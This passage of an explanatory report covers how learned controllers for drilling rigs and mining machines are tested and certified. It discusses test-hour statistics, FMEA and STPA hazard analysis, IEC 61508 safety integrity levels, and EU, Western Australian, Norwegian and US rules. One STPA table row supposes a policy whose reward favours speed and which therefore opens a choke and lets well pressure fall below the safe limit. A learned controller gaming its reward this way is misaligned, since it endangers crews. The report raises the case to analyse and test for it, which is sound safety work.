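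Advisory mode tests the policy on real ground with a real crew. It can reveal recommendations that arrive too late or that drillers do not understand. But it shares some of replay's limitations, because nobody learns what a rejected recommendation would have done. If drillers reject 50 of 1,000 recommendations and the dangerous ones are among them, the 950 they accept will make the policy look safer than it is. Advisory mode also suits only slow decisions, because a driller can approve a new weight on bit every few minutes but not a new choke position every second.

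Supervised closed-loop operation is the first stage at which the policy's commands determine its next readings on the real machine, so it can reveal oscillation, actuator delays and conflicts with other controllers. But the supervisor may not be able to prevent an accident. The excavator in the previous section needed more than 6 metres to stop its swinging bucket, and the bucket would travel another 6.4 metres if the supervisor took one second to react. The software therefore needs to stop for people by itself.

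The company also has to decide how to count the supervisor's interventions. Suppose a supervisor takes over 40 times in 2,000 hours and no accident occurs. The failure rate is 0.02 per hour if every takeover counts as a failure and zero if none do, even though some takeovers may have prevented accidents. Engineers can reconstruct each takeover in a simulator to estimate what would have happened without it, but the estimate depends on the simulator.

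### How many hours are enough

The 3/n rule used earlier for accidents also applies to a controller's failures. After n independent hours without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the hourly failure rate is about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below one failure per 10,000 hours therefore takes about 30,000 failure-free hours, and showing that it is below one per million hours takes about 3 million.

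A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the test must run for about 47,000 hours instead of 30,000. A controller with a true failure rate of 0.00001 per hour, ten times better than required, still has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 30,000 hours. Companies should decide before the test how they will treat a failure, because even a poor controller will eventually pass if they restart the count after each one.

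The calculation also assumes that test conditions resemble future operating conditions. Suppose a 30,000-hour test with no failures includes only 600 hours in hard rock. The bound from the whole test is 3/30,000, or 0.0001 failures per hour, but the rate in hard rock could be as high as 3/600, or 0.005 per hour. If half the drilling hours on the next well are in hard rock, failures there could raise the average rate to 0.0025 per hour, 25 times the bound from the whole test. Test hours are more informative if the company records the ground, weather and machine for each one and reports a separate bound for each condition.

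Retraining weakens the inference in another way, because the accident-free hours were recorded under the old policy. Ten machines that each work 2,000 hours a year accumulate 20,000 hours annually. If the company retrains the policy every three months, each version gets only 5,000 hours, and the bound on the accident rate never falls below 0.0006 per hour. A company that wants strong statistical evidence therefore has a reason to retrain less often. Engineers can argue that the old hours still count where both versions give the same commands, but they have to show that those commands also lead to the same situations.

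### Broken parts and unsafe commands

Testing for millions of hours is rarely practical, so engineers also search deliberately for dangerous situations. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts with a list of components. For each one, analysts work out how it could fail, what would happen and how someone would detect the failure. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson and colleagues developed at MIT, starts with the harm to avoid and the commands that could cause it. Analysts then look for reasons a controller might give such a command, including reasons other than a broken part.

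The command to open the choke in the earlier managed pressure drilling (MPD) example shows the difference. The well is at 476 bar (441 from the fluid's weight, 15 from friction and 20 from the choke), and it takes a kick if the pressure falls below 460 bar. An FMEA would list that example's biased choke sensor as one entry, with a kick as the effect and a gauge near the bit as a way to detect the fault. Other entries would cover a stuck valve or a damaged cable.

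STPA considers four ways in which the same command can be unsafe:

| How the command is unsafe | Example | Possible cause with no broken part |
|---|---|---|
| Given when it should not be | The choke opens fully while the pressure is on target, leaving 456 bar | The reward favours speed, and lower pressure can make drilling faster |
| Not given when needed | The pumps restart but the choke stays at 35 bar, giving 491 bar, which may fracture the rock | Two programs can move the choke, and each leaves it to the other |
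| Given too early or too late | The choke opens to 20 bar before the pumps are running, leaving 461 bar | The pumps in the training simulator started faster than the real ones |
| Continued too long or stopped too soon | The choke opens past 20 bar to 3 bar, leaving 459 bar | The pressure readings arrive late |

An FMEA limited to broken components would miss all four causes, and would also have missed the October 2018 truck collision, in which every component worked as intended. In practice, some analysts extend FMEA to software functions and human errors, which makes the difference smaller. FMEA also remains the better way to identify which cable or valve needs a backup.

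STPA suits learned controllers because analysts can identify an unsafe command without understanding the network that produces it. Engineers can also turn each row of the table into a test. For the third row, they could simulate 1,000 pump restarts at different speeds and count how often the choke opens too soon. But STPA does not estimate how likely each command is, and analysts can still overlook a cause. For example, a team that did not know about the second program would probably leave it out of the second row.

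### Safety integrity levels and learned software

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for functional safety, the part of safety that depends on a control or protection system working correctly. It ranks safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4. For a function that runs continuously or is needed often, each level sets a limit on dangerous failures per hour. The last column below gives the test length that the 3/n rule implies for that limit, though the standard does not require a test that long.

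| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free hours needed to show this by testing alone |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | Below 0.00001 | 300,000 |
| SIL 2 | Below 0.000001 | 3 million |
| SIL 3 | Below 0.0000001 | 30 million |
| SIL 4 | Below 0.00000001 | 300 million |

For a rarely needed function, such as an emergency shutdown, the levels instead limit the probability that it fails when needed. The limit is 10% for SIL 1, 1% for SIL 2 and 0.1% for SIL 3. About 300 successful activations in a row would support a figure below 1%, if the test conditions resemble real emergencies. Engineers could run these tests in a few weeks. This is a strong practical reason to rely on a simple, separate shutdown function, because its reliability is much easier to demonstrate than the learned controller's.

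Engineers usually calculate hardware failure rates from data on the parts. Software does not wear out, so IEC 61508 calls for development methods that become stricter at higher safety integrity levels. Engineers write down the requirements, trace them to the code, review the code and measure how much of it their tests have run. These methods work poorly for neural networks. Engineers cannot trace a requirement such as "do not open the choke below 465 bar" to any single weight. Measuring how much code the tests have run is also uninformative, because a typical network performs the same multiplications for every input, so one test can run all of its code.

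The 2010 edition of the standard's software part recommends against using artificial intelligence to correct faults at SIL 2 and above. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on artificial intelligence and functional safety, offers guidance but sets no requirements, so a company cannot certify a learned controller simply by following it.

IEC 61511 applies the same approach to the process industries, where a typical safety function consists of a sensor, a logic unit and a valve. The standard keeps this safety equipment largely separate from the ordinary control system. A company can generally claim at most a tenfold risk reduction from the ordinary control system. If a learned choke controller is part of that system, more test hours will not raise this limit, and any further reduction has to come from other protection.

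ISO 17757 covers autonomous and semi-autonomous earth-moving and mining machines, including how they determine their position, detect obstacles, navigate and communicate. It is more relevant to the mining incidents described earlier than a general software standard is. However, a requirement to detect obstacles does not specify how many kinds of obstacle, dust or weather developers must include when they test a learned detector.

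Standards are voluntary unless a law, regulator or contract makes them binding. Even voluntary standards can matter in court or during an inspection, because they help show what a careful company would have done.

### Western Australia's code of practice

*Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia* (2015), published by the state's Department of Mines and Petroleum, is a code of practice for autonomous trucks, loaders, drills and dozers. It covers machines according to what they do, regardless of whether their software is learned, and excludes underground coal mines. The department wrote it in a working group with mine operators and equipment manufacturers. In 2014, the group took part in a workshop on the intent and content of ISO 17757, which was then in development. The workshop was jointly hosted with the ISO committee responsible for the standard.

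In the code, "must" marks an existing legal requirement and "should" marks a recommendation. Courts may use the code to decide what was reasonably practicable, and inspectors may refer to it when they order improvements or prohibit work. A mine can use a method other than the code's if it is at least as safe. The department issued the code under the Mines Safety and Inspection Act 1994, but the state's Work Health and Safety Act 2020 has since taken over most of that Act's safety role, so mines need to check how the code applies today.

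Under the code, system builders should set performance specifications, provide evidence of testing and tell the mine operating the system which risks remain. The mine should assess the risks at its own site, train its workers, manage changes and investigate incidents with the builder. For a learned controller, it would be useful for the builder's description of the remaining risks to include the ground, weather and machines represented in the training data. Without this information, the mine cannot easily recognise conditions that the builder never tested.

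The code's listed methods for finding hazards include a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which a team considers what would happen if a quantity such as flow were higher, lower or absent, and layers of protection analysis (LOPA), which estimates the likelihood that successive safeguards all fail. The code also favours keeping autonomous machines apart from crewed ones and stopping work in bad weather. Both measures would have helped in several of the incidents described earlier, whatever kind of software the trucks used.

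The code covers retraining less clearly. It recommends that mines seek advice if someone changes the design specifications or components after commissioning. A retrained policy may run on the same computer and meet the same written specification, yet start slowing later when a truck approaches. A mine can address this by treating every new set of network weights as a change that needs its own risk assessment.

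### The EU Machinery Regulation

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), is binding law and will apply from 20 January 2027. Until then, manufacturers follow the Machinery Directive. Machines placed on the market under the directive before that date may stay on sale.

The strictest procedure covers safety components that use machine learning to perform a safety function and whose behaviour is "fully or partially self-evolving". It also covers similar systems built into a machine, but not the rest of the machine. A safety function carries out a measure designed to eliminate or reduce a risk, and its failure could increase that risk. Learned software that stops an excavator when it detects a person would clearly perform a safety function. A policy that only decides how to fill the bucket generally would not, even though its mistakes could hurt someone.

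The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* explains that assessment by an independent body is compulsory in this category. Manufacturers of conventional devices that detect people can declare conformity themselves if they fully apply harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements, according to draft minutes of the Machinery Expert Group (2026), which advises the European Commission. Otherwise they also need an independent body. In April 2026, the Commission was still preparing its first decision listing such standards under the new regulation.

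The regulation does not define "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether the term covers controllers that stop learning before they go on sale, as most learned controllers do. Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, argues that whether a system is self-evolving depends on what it can do, not only on when it learns. On that reading, a network with fixed weights could need independent assessment. Intertek sells such assessments, so it has an interest in a broad interpretation.

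The regulation's text partly supports both sides. Its risk assessment rules refer to the "intended evolution" of a machine's behaviour after it goes on the market, which suggests a system that keeps changing. But one reason for placing a product in the strict category is uncertainty about how to assess the risks of new technology, and that uncertainty also applies to a fixed network. The Commission's guide may help, but IBF Solutions, a consultancy, reports that the available draft chapters could still change. Until the guide is final, the maker of a fixed learned person detector would take a legal risk by relying on self-declaration.

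### Requirements for the control system

The European Union's regulation also covers control systems, and many of its requirements for them apply to both learned and conventional software. The manufacturer must set the limits of each safety function during the risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may then change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, including while the machine is learning. The machine may still adapt while it works. For example, a digging policy could adjust to wet clay as long as it cannot change the distance at which the excavator stops for a person.

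Machines with self-evolving behaviour that work with varying degrees of autonomy must stay within their defined task and movement space, and it must be possible to correct them at any time. Their safety software must record data about its safety-related decisions, and the manufacturer must keep this data available for a year. For control systems generally, a log must identify each version of the safety software for five years after it is uploaded. Investigators could use these records to establish which version was running before an accident, although a log of a network's inputs and outputs may not explain its decision.

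Other rules address failures that have already happened with conventional automation. Losing or regaining a communication link must not lead to a hazardous situation, and the machine must not start unexpectedly. A machine in automatic mode may restart without a person's approval only if this creates no hazard. The movements of the two Western Australian trucks that drove off in December 2019 while operators were trying to board them would probably have breached these rules.

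The regulation also requires an emergency stop to work as quickly as possible "without creating additional risks". An abrupt pump shutdown on a land rig can cause a kick, so the manufacturer would have to plan how the rig stops as well as how fast.

Retraining a controller after sale could count as a "substantial modification", which makes whoever carries it out responsible as a manufacturer. A change meets this definition only if the manufacturer did not plan it, it creates a hazard or increases a risk, and it requires either new protective equipment that affects the safety control system or extra measures for stability or strength. An unplanned update may fall outside the definition if a lower speed limit would control the added risk. Planned updates also fall outside it, so the original risk assessment has to cover the updates that the manufacturer expects to make.

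Lawmakers clearly had construction sites in mind. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), which reproduces the text Parliament adopted that April, gives them as an example of the unstructured places where newer machines will work. But the regulation excludes mobile offshore units and the machinery installed on them, so it would not cover a learned choke controller installed on a drillship, though it could cover the same controller on a land rig.

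### What the 2026 Omnibus changed

The EU's AI Act sets separate duties for high-risk AI systems, and manufacturers faced the prospect of complying with both that act and machinery law. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and removed most of the overlap for machinery. Only a few provisions of the AI Act now apply directly to high-risk AI in machines, including the classification rule and an article on testing in real-world conditions.

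The Commission must add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect the AI Act's rules on risk management, training data, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028. Incident reporting could eventually help fill the gaps in the public record. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, an analysis by a French occupational-risk organisation, concludes that manufacturers should not in principle need a separate assessment under the AI Act, but that the practical effect depends on the added requirements.

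The *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026), from Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy, confirms that the Machinery Regulation will still apply from 20 January 2027. The Omnibus did not postpone it, although IBF Solutions reports that industry representatives had asked for a delay of at least 24 months to its AI provisions. For up to about 18 months after the start date, the existing rules on self-evolving safety functions will apply without the additional AI requirements.

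The Omnibus also changed the AI Act's definition of a safety component, which is one of the criteria for classifying a system as high-risk. A component qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. According to the introductory text, systems intended solely for performance optimisation or automation do not serve a safety function. That seems to exclude software that only raises the rate of penetration (ROP). But if a bad set point could cause a blowout, the software might still qualify because its failure would endanger people. The Commission will need to clarify in its additions how the definition applies to learned controllers that run a machine without a safety purpose.

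### Rules in Norway and the United States

Norway regulates offshore drilling through binding rules that mostly set goals and let companies choose how to meet them. Its Facilities Regulations require companies to set criteria for developing, testing and using new technology, and those criteria must represent the conditions in which the technology will operate. This would count against approving a learned controller after testing it on only a few easy wells. In a 2025 audit of automated drilling at Vår Energi, the regulator, Havtil, found breaches in technology qualification and other areas.

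Ottermo and colleagues cite two further rules on the evidence that companies collect once a system is running. Section 19 of the Management Regulations requires companies to collect safety data, and section 49 of the Activities Regulations requires them to evaluate their maintenance using records of equipment performance and condition. Neither rule specifically requires a company to record a policy's version or how often drillers override it, but both kinds of data would help it meet the general duty to collect safety data. IEC 61508, IEC 61511 and the industry's guideline 070, which adapts them to Norwegian petroleum work, are guidance on how to comply with the regulations.

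In the United States, legal duties depend on where the machine works. The Occupational Safety and Health Act requires employers to protect workers from recognised serious hazards. This duty covers a construction excavator whatever software it runs. The federal standard that requires hazard analysis at many chemical plants exempts oil and gas well drilling, but offshore operators must have a safety management system that includes hazard analysis and a procedure for managing changes. The federal mine regulator issued a rule in December 2023 requiring written safety programmes for mobile equipment used on the surface.

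These American rules are binding but do not set a specific test for learned controllers. An offshore company could reasonably treat retraining as a change that needs review, and a mine could include its driverless trucks in its written programme. Either operator would still have to decide how many hours of testing are enough and which changes to the learned policy require more testing.
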